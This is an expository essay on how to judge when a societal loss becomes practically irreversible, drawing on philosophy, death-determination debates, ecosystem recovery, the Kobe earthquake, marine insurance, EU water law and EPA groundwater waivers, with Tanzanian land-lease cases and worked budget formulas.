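# Criteria for judging when a societal loss has become practically irreversible

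## What it means for a loss to be irreversible in practice

A societal loss is practically irreversible when people could in principle undo it but are very unlikely to do so within the period that matters to them. Such losses fall between those a country routinely recovers from, such as a recession or a school fire, and those that are irreversible in principle, such as the burning of the only copy of an unread manuscript. For example, a craft may die with its last practitioners, though patient experimenters might rediscover it. A government may abolish an independent statistics office that later governments could refound but never do. Similarly, if doctors or programmers lose a skill because artificial intelligence (AI) now does the task, it is an open question whether the skill would return once somebody wanted it.

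A definition of "irreversible" can help a government decide what to protect only if it covers some losses and not others. Taken literally, the word covers every loss, because time does not run backwards, as *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out. It can also be read to cover hardly any change, because enough time, energy and money could undo the effects of nearly any change. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013), which cites *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (Humphrey, 2001) for this second reading, requires a useful definition to avoid both results.

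The word "irreversible" is confusing partly because so many disciplines use it. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. The thermodynamic sense, which comes from nineteenth-century work on heat and entropy, can't be used to sort losses, because no real process is fully reversible in that sense and the term doesn't imply that a change is bad. Doctors use the word more narrowly, for the loss of a bodily function that no treatment can restore. Economists are concerned with the cost of reversing a decision and the options it closes off.

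Researchers who rely on the word "irreversible" seldom say which sense they intend. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened 996 scientific articles in full and found 91 in which "irreversible" or "reversible" was important to the argument. Of these, 74.7% gave no definition. The review covers only natural science and excludes studies of combined social and ecological systems, so the figure cannot be generalized to historians or political scientists.

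Where definitions exist, small differences in wording matter. Buhr and colleagues quote two from successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The older one compares the time natural recovery takes with the time the damage took, while the newer one compares it with "the time scale of interest". Suppose a lake turns foul in five years and would take fifty to clear. Its state is irreversible under the older definition, but under the newer one the answer depends on whose time scale is used. The loss is irreversible for a town council planning twenty years ahead, but not for someone considering the next three centuries. Both definitions also consider only recovery by natural processes, so they are a poor fit for courts or professions, which mostly come back only if people rebuild them.

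### Reversible for whom

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, on a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost. The cost of revoking depends on time, so a change that is cheap to reverse this year may be ruinously expensive to reverse in thirty years. Substitutability depends on whether people value the lost thing for what it does or for being that particular thing, which also affects what would count as restoring it.

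These three marks leave open whose costs and whose time are at stake. Pols and Romijn fill the gap by making reversibility relational: a change is reversible or irreversible for some party, which may be one person or all of humanity. They call a change irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions together:

- The party can expect the effects to last for its lifetime or longer.
- The party lacks the capacities and resources to undo them, and cannot acquire these.
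- The effects include the destruction of something that the party has reason to regard as non-substitutable, or the creation of something that it has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

Pols and Romijn's main case is the Tanzanian government's practice of granting foreign investors 99-year leases on land. Such a lease may well be reversible for the country, which will outlast it, but it is irreversible for the smallholders who farmed the land. Similarly, a minority targeted by a discriminatory law cannot repeal it, though the government can. Pols and Romijn call such changes locally irreversible. A change is universally irreversible when all of humanity together could not meaningfully reverse it, and their example is a language whose last speaker has died.

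The relational view solves the original puzzle well, because "long" and "expensive" now mean long and expensive for a particular party. Two difficulties remain when that party is a society. First, a person has a lifetime, but it is hard to say what the lifetime of a profession or a nation is, so anyone judging a society's loss has to state the period they are using. Second, the definition covers only whether the party *can* undo the change, and plenty of societies have had the means to restore something but have not done so.

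### "Cannot" and "will not" in the definition of death

Doctors have argued about this difference between being unable to reverse a loss and choosing not to. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, the American model law of 1980, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all brain functions have irreversibly stopped. Some organ donors die after doctors withdraw life support that has become futile. According to *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* (Delmonico, 2010), the team then observes at least two but no more than five minutes without circulation before declaring death. Nobody has shown by then that resuscitation would fail, but the team has decided not to try it.

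The neurologist James Bernat distinguishes "irreversible", the legal term, from "permanent". A loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore it. It is permanent if the function will not return by itself and nobody will intervene to restore it. Every irreversible loss is therefore permanent, but some permanent losses could be reversed if someone intervened. In *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), Bernat defends testing only for permanence when determining death, arguing that irreversibility follows quickly and inevitably once circulation has permanently stopped.

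Critics reply that this substitutes permanence for irreversibility, which is a different concept. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium on the practice, repeats an example from the philosopher Don Marquis. Joe's heart stops, and Fred, a physician beside him, could resuscitate him but refuses because Joe is a rival. If a permanent loss counts as an irreversible one, Joe was already dead when Fred refused, and Fred did nothing wrong. *Death, unity, and the brain* adds that the permanence test is partly self-fulfilling, because the decision not to intervene lowers the chance of recovery that the test is meant to rule out.

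Defining "irreversible" strictly as "cannot be reversed" does not remove the problem, because what medicine can do keeps changing. *Brain death debates* notes that ventilators already take over breathing after the brainstem has stopped controlling it. It distinguishes losses that nothing could ever reverse from losses that are irreversible in one setting and perhaps reversible in another. Egonsson (2009), in *Death and irreversibility*, accepts that whether a loss can be reversed always depends on circumstances, but finds permanence, meaning that the loss will not be reversed, no less problematic. Expert opinion has nevertheless moved towards permanence. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, surveyed some forty specialists, who agreed on it as the standard. The paper treats that agreement as a reason to revise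 laws that still refer to irreversibility.

Practical irreversibility in a society resembles Bernat's "permanent", which means that a loss will not be reversed, rather than that it cannot be. Whether it will be reversed depends partly on what people decide. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how societies differ from patients. In a body without circulation, a loss that will not be reversed soon becomes one that cannot be, so permanence can serve as evidence of irreversibility. A dissolved institution may remain restorable for a century without anyone restoring it. Doctors also know that nobody will resuscitate the patient, because the choice is theirs. Making the same judgement about a society requires forecasting the choices of many people, including some not yet born, which is much less reliable.

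Marquis's objection applies here with little change. If a ministry could restore a lost service but refuses, it cannot cite that refusal as proof that nothing could be done. The loss may be practically irreversible for the people who relied on the service, but the ministry is still responsible for it.

### When removing the cause is not enough

Some losses persist even after people deal with whatever caused them, a property called hysteresis. If warming melted much of Greenland's ice sheet, for example, cooling the world back to today's temperature would not restore it. Regrowth is a different process from melting and is far slower. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), rebuilding the lost ice would require temperatures below pre-industrial levels.

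Hysteresis makes reversal harder, but not always impossible. Ecologists treat impossible reversal as a separate, stronger case, in which the system does not shift back however far people reverse the cause. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. According to a study of tipping points that Buhr and colleagues reviewed, the only general way to find out without prior knowledge of a system is to reverse the pressure on it and watch. Buhr and colleagues also quote the climate scientist Tim Lenton: "Reversibility in principle does not mean that changes will be reversible in practice."

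Stopping the cause of a societal loss, for example by repealing a law, ending a subsidy or switching off a machine, does not show whether the loss has begun to mend.

### Severity, duration, lock-in and existential catastrophe

Practical irreversibility is different from severity, though the two are easy to confuse. A financial panic can do enormous damage and leave little trace after ten years, while a dialect spoken by forty people may disappear permanently without anyone outside the area noticing. Irreversible changes can also be beneficial, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example of one that usually is.

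How long a loss has lasted is often weak evidence of whether it can be reversed, since it may have lasted because nobody has yet tried to undo it. Recovery can also be slow. A replanted oak wood takes generations to mature, but after thirty years it is not beyond recovery, because the trees are growing. A loss can also be practically irreversible on its first day, if the only people able to repair it died in the same event.

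Lock-in is a state that keeps itself in place, usually because those who benefit from it resist change. An example is a regime that bans a minority language and jails its teachers. The lock-in may end abruptly when the regime falls, but if the last speaker has died by then, the language stays lost even though nobody is suppressing it. Lock-in can therefore cause a practically irreversible loss by outlasting the people who would have repaired it. Ending a lock-in requires defeating the resistance, while reversing a loss that nobody is enforcing requires someone to rebuild what was lost.

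A loss can be practically irreversible without being an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk as the threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a good future. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions concern the whole human future, but a fishing town can lose its fishery, its trade and most of its young people beyond any likely recovery without changing humanity's prospects. The time scales also differ. Bostrom uses "permanent" to mean for all time, while a practically irreversible loss need only outlast the period that matters to the people who bear it.

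### Why the distinction matters, and a working definition

Much policy rests on the assumption that a society can absorb damage now and repair it later. This is often sensible for recoverable losses, because a later generation may be richer and know more. When a loss is practically irreversible, the repair never comes, so postponing it means accepting the loss permanently. Global Tipping Points describes this problem in climate policy, where current adaptation plans mostly adjust existing systems and reduce near-term risks. These plans would probably not be enough for communities facing deep and lasting disruption. Such communities would also need compensation for what they cannot get back, and the institutions that would pay it are already short of money.

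Officials can also make the opposite mistake and write off a loss that people could still repair. Money and volunteers then go elsewhere, and the loss becomes irreversible in practice. Buhr and colleagues warn against treating the probable irreversibility of global environmental change as a reason to give up on local restoration, where at least partial recovery is often possible. A usable definition has to guard against both errors, so it must specify the group, the period and the standard of repair.

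A loss is practically irreversible for a specified group, period and degree of restoration if someone could in principle reverse it, but the group, even with whatever help it can realistically expect, is very unlikely to recover what it lost to that degree within that period. If the standard is full use of the old fields, losing land to a 99-year lease very probably meets this definition for a Tanzanian smallholder over a working life, but probably does not for the Tanzanian state over two centuries.

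## What would count as restoring what was lost

That definition doesn't say how much must be restored, and the degree people choose can decide whether a loss counts as irreversible before anyone has looked at cost or time. Pols and Romijn describe a case from Kisarawe, a Tanzanian district where the British company Sun Biofuels set up a plantation. The company destroyed a swamp that gave villagers water in the dry months. Villagers had walked 15 to 30 minutes to fetch water, and afterwards they had to walk up to 10 kilometres.

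Whether the villagers can recover depends on what they are trying to get back. If it is the swamp, somebody has to dig out the soil with heavy machinery that the villagers can't afford to hire, and then wait for the wetland to return. If it is water close to home, a well might be enough. The villagers may also have valued having water that nobody could charge them for, in which case a company tap would replace only part of what they lost. The company could also leave the water problem unsolved and offer them something else, such as money.

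Restoration has at least four possible targets: the original thing, its function, its value to the people who had it, and compensation by something else. For villagers acting alone, the loss in Kisarawe is close to permanent if the target is the original swamp, but perhaps fairly cheap to repair if the target is a nearby supply of water.

### Original, function, value and compensation

People are often content with a functional substitute for what they lost. Pols and Romijn give the example of a pair of snail tongs. If a guest breaks yours and buys you new ones, you probably don't mind that they aren't the old pair, because you valued the tongs only for what they did. But a community that loses a sacred grove may reject a newly planted one, however healthy the trees, because it valued the old grove for itself. Pols and Romijn say the same of ancestral graves and works of art.

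Something irreplaceable can still be recovered while it exists, so whether a substitute would be adequate becomes decisive only once the original is gone. Sun Biofuels also enclosed an ancestral graveyard in its plantation and barred the public from it. No other plot of land could have replaced the graveyard, but the company eased the restriction some years later, after pressure from local organizations and the press.

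Function can also be harder to restore than appearance. Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems*, report that wetlands whose water flows, plants and animals appear natural may still process nutrients poorly a century after restoration. Whether such a wetland counts as restored depends on whether it is judged by its appearance or by how well it cleans water.

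Measurements of function also can't show whether something has been restored unless the assessor knows what a healthy value would be. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* combines 582 measured effects from 66 studies of efforts to restore stream channels and flows. Gross primary production, the rate at which plants and algae build organic matter, was higher in degraded streams than in healthy reference streams, so a rise after restoration could mean that a stream was getting worse. Similarly, a rise in the number of court judgments might mean that the courts are working again, or that judges are deciding cases without hearing arguments.

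Compensation is the loosest of the four targets, and Pols and Romijn separate it from substitution. If a community gives up its land rights in return for a school and a hospital, the exchange may be fair, but the community does not get its land back. Sun Biofuels never delivered the clinic it promised, but even that clinic could not have replaced the honey, charcoal and wild food that people took from the land. A lump sum is also soon spent, while the loss of the land continues. In a second Tanzanian case, the Dutch company Bioshape paid 12 US dollars per hectare for a 99-year lease. Pols and Romijn consider such exchanges ethically problematic for this reason, unless the money goes into lasting improvements.

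An assessment should record compensation separately from restoration. Otherwise a government could make any loss count as "reversible" by paying for it, even if what was lost cannot come back.

### Lost flexibility and the loss of something distinctive

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a harm is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, attributes this to two ideas of irreversibility. One, from economics, is that a harm is irreversible if it closes off choices people may want later, when they know more. The other, from environmental ethics, is that a harm is irreversible if it destroys something qualitatively unlike anything else, which no amount of money or other goods can equal. Sunstein thinks the economic idea fits climate change best and the ethical idea fits the extinction of species.

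Calling something distinctive means only that the money people would accept for its loss does not give them back anything like it. People may still put a limit on what they would spend to keep it. As Sunstein points out, they will pay only up to a certain amount to protect an endangered species.

These two ideas lead to different targets. A substitute can restore flexibility. Sunstein later extended both ideas to public health, where they apply to problems such as the overuse of antibiotics. If bacteria become resistant to a drug, doctors lose the option of curing an infection, but a new drug that kills the same bacteria restores that option without any need for the old one.

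Sunstein cites the view that an artificial watercourse could not adequately replace a wild river, because people valued the river partly for its origins and history. If origin does matter, the loss is irreversible in principle, since engineers could not recreate the river's history even if they copied its course. If people cared only about the fish, the scenery and the boating, engineers could restore the river, though at great expense. Sunstein accepts that some readers will find the idea that nature has intrinsic value implausible, and measuring the river would not settle their disagreement with those who believe it.

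Both kinds of loss can occur together. Suppose a government re-establishes a statistics office fifteen years after it was abolished. Ministers can again find out how many people are unemployed, so the lost option has returned. But nobody can go back and survey households for the missing years, so the record will always have a gap. A single verdict on whether the loss was reversed would therefore be misleading.

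### The old level or the old path

Even when everyone agrees on what they want back, they still have to choose a baseline. Suppose a country's output falls by 20%, from 100 to 80, and then grows by 3% a year. Annual output passes its old level in the eighth year, when it reaches about 101. But if output would also have grown by 3% a year without the fall, it would have reached almost 127 by then. The country stays 20% below that path for as long as the two growth rates are equal.

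In general, if output falls by a share $d$ and then grows at a rate $g$, while the old path would have grown at a rate $h$, the number of years needed to regain the old path is

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-d}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)}$$

Setting $h$ to zero gives the time needed to regain the old level. When $g$ equals $h$, the denominator is zero and the economy never catches up. If the old path grew by 3% a year, the country would catch up in about 23 years by growing at 4%, or in 11 to 12 years at 5%.

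Returning to the old path is sometimes easier than returning to the old level. Suppose a mining town's output would have shrunk by 2% a year anyway. If a flood cuts output by 20% at once and output then stays flat, the town is back on its old path in about 11 years without having rebuilt anything, but it never regains its old level. A critic who judged recovery by the old level would blame the flood for a decline that was coming anyway.

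A further difficulty is that nobody can observe how a society would have developed without the loss. The 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, killed 6,432 people and completely destroyed more than 100,000 buildings. According to *Long-term Recovery from the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake Disaster* (Hayashi, 2010), Japan's disaster rules at the time supported only *fukkyū*, restoring things to their original form, and had no concept of *fukkō*, or wider recovery. An engineer can check whether a road is back in its original form, but it is much harder to tell whether a city is as prosperous as it would have been without the earthquake.

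duPont, Noy and colleagues (2015), in *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster*, estimated the missing path by combining data from cities that the earthquake had not affected. They weighted these cities so that the combination resembled Kobe before 1995. For population, the imaginary Kobe was 45% Kitakyushu, 40% Sapporo, 14% Nagoya and 1% Yokohama. Measured this way, incomes in the real Kobe stayed below the expected path for more than fifteen years. Population was about 2% below it after fifteen years, but the method gave gaps of similar size for places that had no earthquake, so that shortfall may be noise.

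Studies with other baselines reached different conclusions. One that duPont and colleagues discuss compared Kobe with the national trend and found that the damage had faded by 2005. Another mostly compared Kobe with its own condition before the earthquake and found a lasting loss, but Japan had entered a long slump a few years earlier, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the slump from those of the earthquake. The estimated path is therefore the better guide here, though duPont and colleagues call some of their results tentative because they could not run every check.

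The boundary of the area assessed also matters. Nishinomiya, a city just east of Kobe, at first lost a larger share of its people than Kobe did, but its population ended up 10% above its expected path. Judging by the data, many people had moved there from the devastated centre. They would count as lost in an assessment of central Kobe but not in one of the whole region.

The level a society had reached before the loss is usually the more useful target for judging whether it can rebuild, because returning to that level shows that people have regained the capacity they once had. The path the society was on before the loss is better for working out how much harm the loss has done. If a report gives only one, readers can easily mistake it for the other.

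### How much restoration is enough

Few losses are ever undone completely, so a test that demands complete reversal would classify almost every loss as irreversible. Eckerström Liedholm's talk *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* uses the example of flour spilled on a kitchen floor. Sweeping up most of it is easy, but finding every particle is nearly impossible. It would be odd to call the spill irreversible for that reason, so the chance of a 100% reversal is a poor measure of reversibility. Eckerström Liedholm instead defines reversibility as the fraction of the effects that is worth reversing, given what else people could do with the same resources.

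In *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems*, Jones, Jones and colleagues (2018) analysed 400 studies of recovery from logging, farming, oil spills and other large disturbances. Most of the measurements used a nearby undisturbed site to estimate what the damaged site would have been like without the disturbance. The ecosystems improved by a median of 2.9% a year, but the improvement slowed over time and they rarely recovered fully.

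Nine years earlier, Jones and Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, reviewed 240 studies and found that most ecosystems can recover within decades, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. The two reviews, which share a lead author, differ partly in their target for recovery, because the earlier one relied on each research team's own judgement of whether its site had recovered. Their results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Only 83 of the 240 studies found that everything measured had recovered, while 90 found a mixture and 67 found no recovery. The average recovery times, typically about ten years and at most 42 for any type of ecosystem, cover only the measurements that did recover. Both reviews are consistent with ecosystems recovering much of what they lost fairly quickly but seldom recovering all of it.

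The flour example is weak because nobody wants the last particles, whereas sometimes the last portion is what people cared about most. Meli, Holl and colleagues (2017), in *A global review of past land use, climate, and active vs. passive*, found that recovering forests matched reference forests within a few decades on the abundance and diversity of species and on chemical functions. But the first species to return are mostly common ones that can live almost anywhere, and rare species that depend on old forest come back slowly, if at all. A forest that has largely recovered for a timber company's purposes may therefore have hardly recovered for somebody who wanted to protect a rare bird.

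A percentage is a fair summary of restoration only if the value is spread roughly evenly across the parts. A bridge with nine of its ten spans rebuilt is 90% complete but can't carry traffic. Anyone setting a target for partial restoration has to specify which parts must be restored, as well as how much.

### Who sets the target

One could object that this freedom to choose the target lets any loss count as either recoverable or irrecoverable. A loose enough target can be met by anything of roughly similar use, which will turn up eventually, while a strict enough one rules out even a perfect copy. Sunstein makes a related point, that whether an act is irreversible depends on how somebody characterizes it.

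Jones and colleagues note that many ecologists have replaced historical conditions with more attainable restoration targets. Since even sites with a present-day reference rarely recover fully, they suggest that expectations may have to shift again, perhaps to the minimum that local people and species need. Lowering the target can be sensible when planning work on a tight budget, but it is dangerous when measuring loss, because each failure to restore something would become a reason to stop counting it as missing.

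The natural answer is that the people who suffered the loss should set the target, just as the relational view measures "long" and "expensive" by their lives and means. This rules out the worst abuses: Sun Biofuels, for example, had no standing to decide that one burial ground was as good as another. It also rules out most of the absurdly strict targets, because hardly anybody wants an old bus timetable or a broken pair of tongs back for its own sake.

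Pols and Romijn raise several problems about a community's consent to a loss that apply equally to its choice of a restoration target. Leaders may be corrupt or incompetent, it is unclear whether a majority is enough, and future members cannot take part. People may also lack crucial information. The villagers who accepted Bioshape's money did not know that the land would later pass permanently to the central government. Money also distorts the choice, because those claiming compensation gain from a strict target and those paying it gain from a loose one. People who no longer miss what they lost may ask for very little.

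Some of these problems have partial remedies. Pols and Romijn count a loss as an irreversible harm only if the community has *reason* to value what has gone and considers it hard to substitute, so a bare assertion is not enough. Somebody still has to judge the reasons, but behaviour from before the loss is useful evidence. Local people had often visited the graveyard in Kisarawe, for example, so they valued that particular site before there was money to be gained from claiming it. A community can also write down what it values while it still has it, before anyone has a claim to make or a payment to avoid.

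Where people still disagree about what to restore, an assessor can report a verdict for each target instead of choosing one. In Kisarawe, the assessor might tell the district government that the villagers are very unlikely to get their swamp back but could have water near their homes again if somebody paid for a well.

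## The cost of reversal compared with the resources available

Whether the Kisarawe villagers get water near their homes again depends on what a well costs and who pays for it. The cost criterion compares the reversal cost with the resources of the people concerned. The reversal cost is everything they must spend or give up to restore what they lost, including upkeep until it sustains itself. Their resources are the money, labour and equipment they have or can realistically obtain within the period that matters to them. If the cost far exceeds the resources, the loss is practically irreversible for that group, even if the repair would be simple.

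When people say that a society "can't afford" to restore something, they may mean that it lacks the means, that restoration isn't worth the price, or that nobody will provide the money. These don't always go together. A rich country could easily afford to reopen a village railway station, but might decide that too few people would use it. A poor district may badly need its hospital rebuilt and have no way to pay. A parliament may have the money to repair a flooded archive and agree that the repair is worth it, yet spend the money on something else every year.

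A forecast of whether a loss will be reversed depends directly on the group's resources and on whether somebody will commit them. Whether restoration is worth its price matters less directly, because people seldom pay for repairs they consider poor value but also leave many worthwhile repairs undone.

### Ships that are not worth repairing

Under the UK's *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, a ship that could be repaired is still a "constructive total loss" if repairing it would cost more than the repaired ship would be worth. Section 57 reserves "actual total loss" for a ship that is destroyed, too damaged to count as a ship any more, or irretrievably lost to its owner. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine insurance*, other insurance law recognizes only damage that can be repaired and damage that cannot.

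A storm-damaged ship that would be worth £20 million after repair is a constructive total loss if the repairs would cost £24 million, even though a shipyard could do the work. If the repairs would cost £18 million, the loss is only partial. However, the cost of future salvage also counts, so if refloating the ship would add another £3 million, it is a constructive total loss.

The owner's wealth doesn't affect this comparison. A shipping company with billions in the bank can still write off a ship that isn't worth the price of repair. Under section 61, the owner may choose to treat the loss as partial or to abandon the ship to the insurer and claim for a total loss. A constructive total loss therefore entitles the owner to stop trying to recover the ship, but doesn't show that the ship can't be recovered.

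The rule works well for ships because they have a market price and the owner can use the insurance money to buy another. Few societal losses are like this. A working court has no market price, and where market prices do exist, they depend on what people can pay. A well used by a few hundred poor farmers might seem not worth repairing if it were valued at what they could pay for the water.

European water law makes a similar comparison for the condition of water bodies, which has no market price. Under the EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000, governments are supposed to bring rivers, lakes and groundwater to "good status", but they may set a weaker goal where this would be infeasible or disproportionately expensive. According to *Less stringent objective*, an entry in the French Glossaire Eau et Biodiversité, the judgement of disproportionate cost is based on a cost-benefit analysis, and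 the gap between the weaker goal and good status must be as small as possible.

A government can also keep the original goal and take longer to reach it. England's *River basin planning guide to alternative objectives* (2021) gives good status by 2027 as an example of an extended deadline, and moderate status by 2015 as an example of a weaker goal. The directive generally limits extensions to two further planning cycles, or twelve years, unless natural conditions prevent a faster recovery. A government that weakens the goal instead has given up on full restoration, at least for now.

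A cost-benefit analysis can justify leaving a river dirty without showing that the country lacked the means to clean it. The word "disproportionate" also leaves room for judgement, and a government that would have to pay for the cleanup has a reason to find the cost too high.

### Groundwater that engineers cannot clean

The United States gives cost a much smaller role in deciding when to stop trying to restore polluted groundwater. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Superfund, the programme for cleaning up the country's most contaminated sites. Superfund aims to make usable groundwater fit for its former uses again, which for drinking water generally means bringing each pollutant below a legal limit. By the early 1990s, a decade of experience had shown that the available technology sometimes could not achieve this. In its *Guidance for Evaluating the Technical Impracticability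 of Ground-Water Restoration* (1993), EPA explained when it would waive a limit for this reason.

Many of the hardest groundwater cleanups involve liquids that are denser than water and don't mix with it, such as the industrial solvent trichloroethylene. These liquids sink below the water table and lodge in pores and cracks in the rock, where they slowly dissolve into the water flowing past. A company can pump out the polluted water and treat it, but the trapped liquid keeps contaminating the water that flows in.

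EPA decides whether to waive a limit by considering whether available techniques could meet it and would do so reliably. Cost is generally a minor factor unless meeting the limit would be "inordinately costly". EPA decides what counts as inordinately costly for each site, and it doesn't require the benefits of meeting the limit to exceed the costs.

A separate "fund-balancing" waiver covers shortages of public money. The government can use it when it is paying for the cleanup and the cost, weighed against the extra protection, would jeopardize work at other sites. Keeping the two waivers separate makes it harder for an agency with a tight budget to call a cleanup technically impossible when it would rather spend the money elsewhere.

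Much of the guidance is meant to stop people from giving up too early. In many cases, EPA wants a cleanup system to be running before anyone decides that restoration is impracticable, because site studies often can't predict how well a system will work. If a system fails because of poor design or operation, such as too few wells or too much time out of service, EPA will generally require a better one rather than accept that restoration is impracticable.

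The results of a cleanup can be hard to interpret even when it is properly monitored. Pollution often falls quickly at first and then levels off. The remaining pollutant may be trapped in rock that pumps can't flush, or the wells may just be in the wrong places. Anyone seeking a waiver must therefore show that no other technique could complete the cleanup.

A waiver also covers as little as possible. If a site contains both chromium and the solvent trichloroethylene, EPA may waive the limit for the solvent and still require the removal of the chromium. At Pinette's Salvage Yard in Maine, about 1,000 gallons of fluid containing toxic compounds called PCBs had spilled from old electrical transformers. According to EPA's 2012 *Summary of Technical Impracticability Waivers at National Priorities List Sites*, the agency waived the state's limit for PCBs there in 1989 because they had bound to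 soil particles underground. It still required treatment to bring benzene and four other chemicals down to set levels.

Between 1988 and 2011, EPA issued 91 of these waivers at 85 sites. Of these, 81 applied only to groundwater, six only to surface water and four to both. Complex geology, such as fractured bedrock, was one reason for 54 of the 85 waivers that involved groundwater. EPA sometimes granted a waiver before cleanup began. In 1988, for example, it waived limits for deep groundwater near the Charles-George landfill in Massachusetts, partly because heavy pumping could have drawn pollution down from shallower layers.

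These waivers are rare. The *Superfund Remedy Report* (2025) counts 1,324 sites where EPA had chosen a groundwater remedy by the end of the 2023 fiscal year. The 85 sites with waivers are about 6% of that total, though the comparison is rough because it leaves out any waivers after 2011 and a few of the 85 involved only surface water. A low rate doesn't show that most polluted groundwater recovers, since a site without a waiver may still be decades from meeting the limits. Waivers may also be difficult to get. When the host of a 2024 EPA training webinar asked participants about their biggest challenge with groundwater, getting a waiver was among the first answers.

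Of the 91 waivers, 56 included information on how long restoration would take, and more than 90% of those gave over 100 years. In its 1993 guidance, EPA treats such long periods as a possible sign of physical obstacles. It bases its decision on the obstacles themselves rather than on a 100-year cutoff, because the models that predict cleanup times are uncertain.

A finding that no available technique will work can also become outdated. In its 2012 summary, EPA noted that engineers had since found ways to treat dense liquids effectively by heating or flushing the ground in place. It warned its regional offices not to rely on old waivers to justify new ones.

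Since then, procedure has changed more than principle. EPA's current web page, *Selecting a Groundwater Remedy*, still lists the 1993 guidance. Woolford and Bertrand (2016), in *Clarification of the Consultation Process for Evaluating the Technical Impracticability of Groundwater*, set out a review process involving EPA headquarters and a checklist of evidence, but made no new policy. They recommended repeating the review if the site or the available techniques changed before the final decision. Where pollution remains, EPA must check at least every five years that its alternative measures still protect people. EPA's *User Guide* (2025) to its online map of waivers has separate markings for redrawn zones and rescinded waivers.

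The EPA's approach is a better model for judging societal losses than the insurance rule, mainly because it requires evidence that the loss itself is hard to reverse, and not just that the repair was half-hearted. Suppose a town says it can't revive its apprenticeship scheme because two attempts have failed. Those failures would be good evidence that the scheme is hard to revive if no employer would take apprentices, but they would be little guide to what a properly funded scheme could achieve if the council closed both after six months to save money.

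The comparison with Superfund is weaker on who will pay. Under Superfund, EPA can often force polluters to pay for cleanup, so it can concentrate on what is technically possible. For most other societal losses, the law cannot force anyone to make repairs, and repair usually depends on what governments choose to spend each year.

### Repairs funded year by year

A country may be rich enough to restore something but spend too little each year ever to finish. Suppose a repair costs 40 billion and the government gives it 0.5 billion a year. If the price stays the same, the work takes 80 years on a constant budget, about 48 years if the budget grows by 2% a year, and about 33 years if it grows by 5%.

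For a repair that costs $C$, with a first-year budget of $b$ that grows at a rate $g$, the number of years is

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 + \frac{gC}{b}\right)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

This assumes that the price stays the same, but wages and materials may become more expensive, and unrepaired buildings keep decaying. If the price of the remaining work rises at a rate $c$ each year, $g$ in the formula becomes $\frac{1+g}{1+c} - 1$. When $c$ equals $g$, this expression is zero and the repair takes $C/b$ years.

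| Yearly growth in budget | Yearly growth in price | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80 |
| 2% | 0% | 48 |
| 5% | 0% | 33 |
| 5% | 2% | 42 |
| 2% | 2% | 80 |
| 0% | 1% | 158 |
| 0% | 2% | Never |

In the last case, each year's budget covers less work than the previous year's, and the government never completes more than about 64% of the project. With a flat budget, the project can be finished only if its price rises by less than about 1.3% a year. Ongoing repairs and uncut funding therefore do not show that a country is on course to finish the work.

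Upkeep can have the same effect. Suppose prices are stable, but every finished part needs yearly maintenance equal to 2% of what it cost to build, paid for from the same 0.5 billion. Once 25 billion worth of work is complete, maintenance would use up the whole budget and the repair could go no further. The reversal cost therefore has to include upkeep until the restored thing can support itself.

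Borrowing the 40 billion at the start would avoid the wait, but payments of 0.5 billion a year wouldn't cover the interest if the rate were above 1.25%.

None of these results show that the country lacks the money for the repair. If its economy produces 2 trillion a year, the whole repair costs 2% of one year's output, and spending 4 billion a year would finish it in a decade. The 80-year estimate would then reflect how much the government wants the repair. For a country that produces 20 billion a year, the same repair costs two years of its entire output, and even a determined government would probably need outside help. An assessor should therefore estimate how long the repair would take both at the present rate of spending and at the highest rate the group could realistically sustain.

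Estimates of the cost and of the money available can both change. Technology, including AI, may make the work cheaper, and governments sometimes find far more money than expected, as many did to rebuild cities after wars. A newly elected government can also cancel funding, so a promise to pay for 33 years is worth much less than the full amount promised.

### Reversible for the state but not for the village

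Whether a loss is practically irreversible can depend heavily on whose resources are counted. In the case of Tanzania's biofuel plantations, digging out the Kisarawe swamp was beyond the villagers' means, but the cost would have been small for the national government or for Sun Biofuels, which belonged to a large British multinational. Either could probably have reversed the damage if it had chosen to.

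Compensation did little to close this gap. In Kilwa, the site of Bioshape's plantation, villagers gave up about 34,500 hectares. At 12 US dollars per hectare, the payment for the 99-year lease came to roughly 414,000 dollars, of which the district government took 60%. That left less than 5 dollars per hectare for the villages, and some communities said they never received any money. In its business plan, the company valued the hardwood it hoped to harvest there at 50 to 150 million dollars.

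Money alone would not have been enough to get the land back. The villagers also needed legal power, a resource at least as scarce for them as money. Tanzanian law gave them no procedure for reversing the transfer of their rights to the state. Lawyers for a Tanzanian land-rights organization tried for several years to address this problem in the High Court, without success. The state, by contrast, can change the law, and in 2012 it cut the maximum length of such leases to 33 years.

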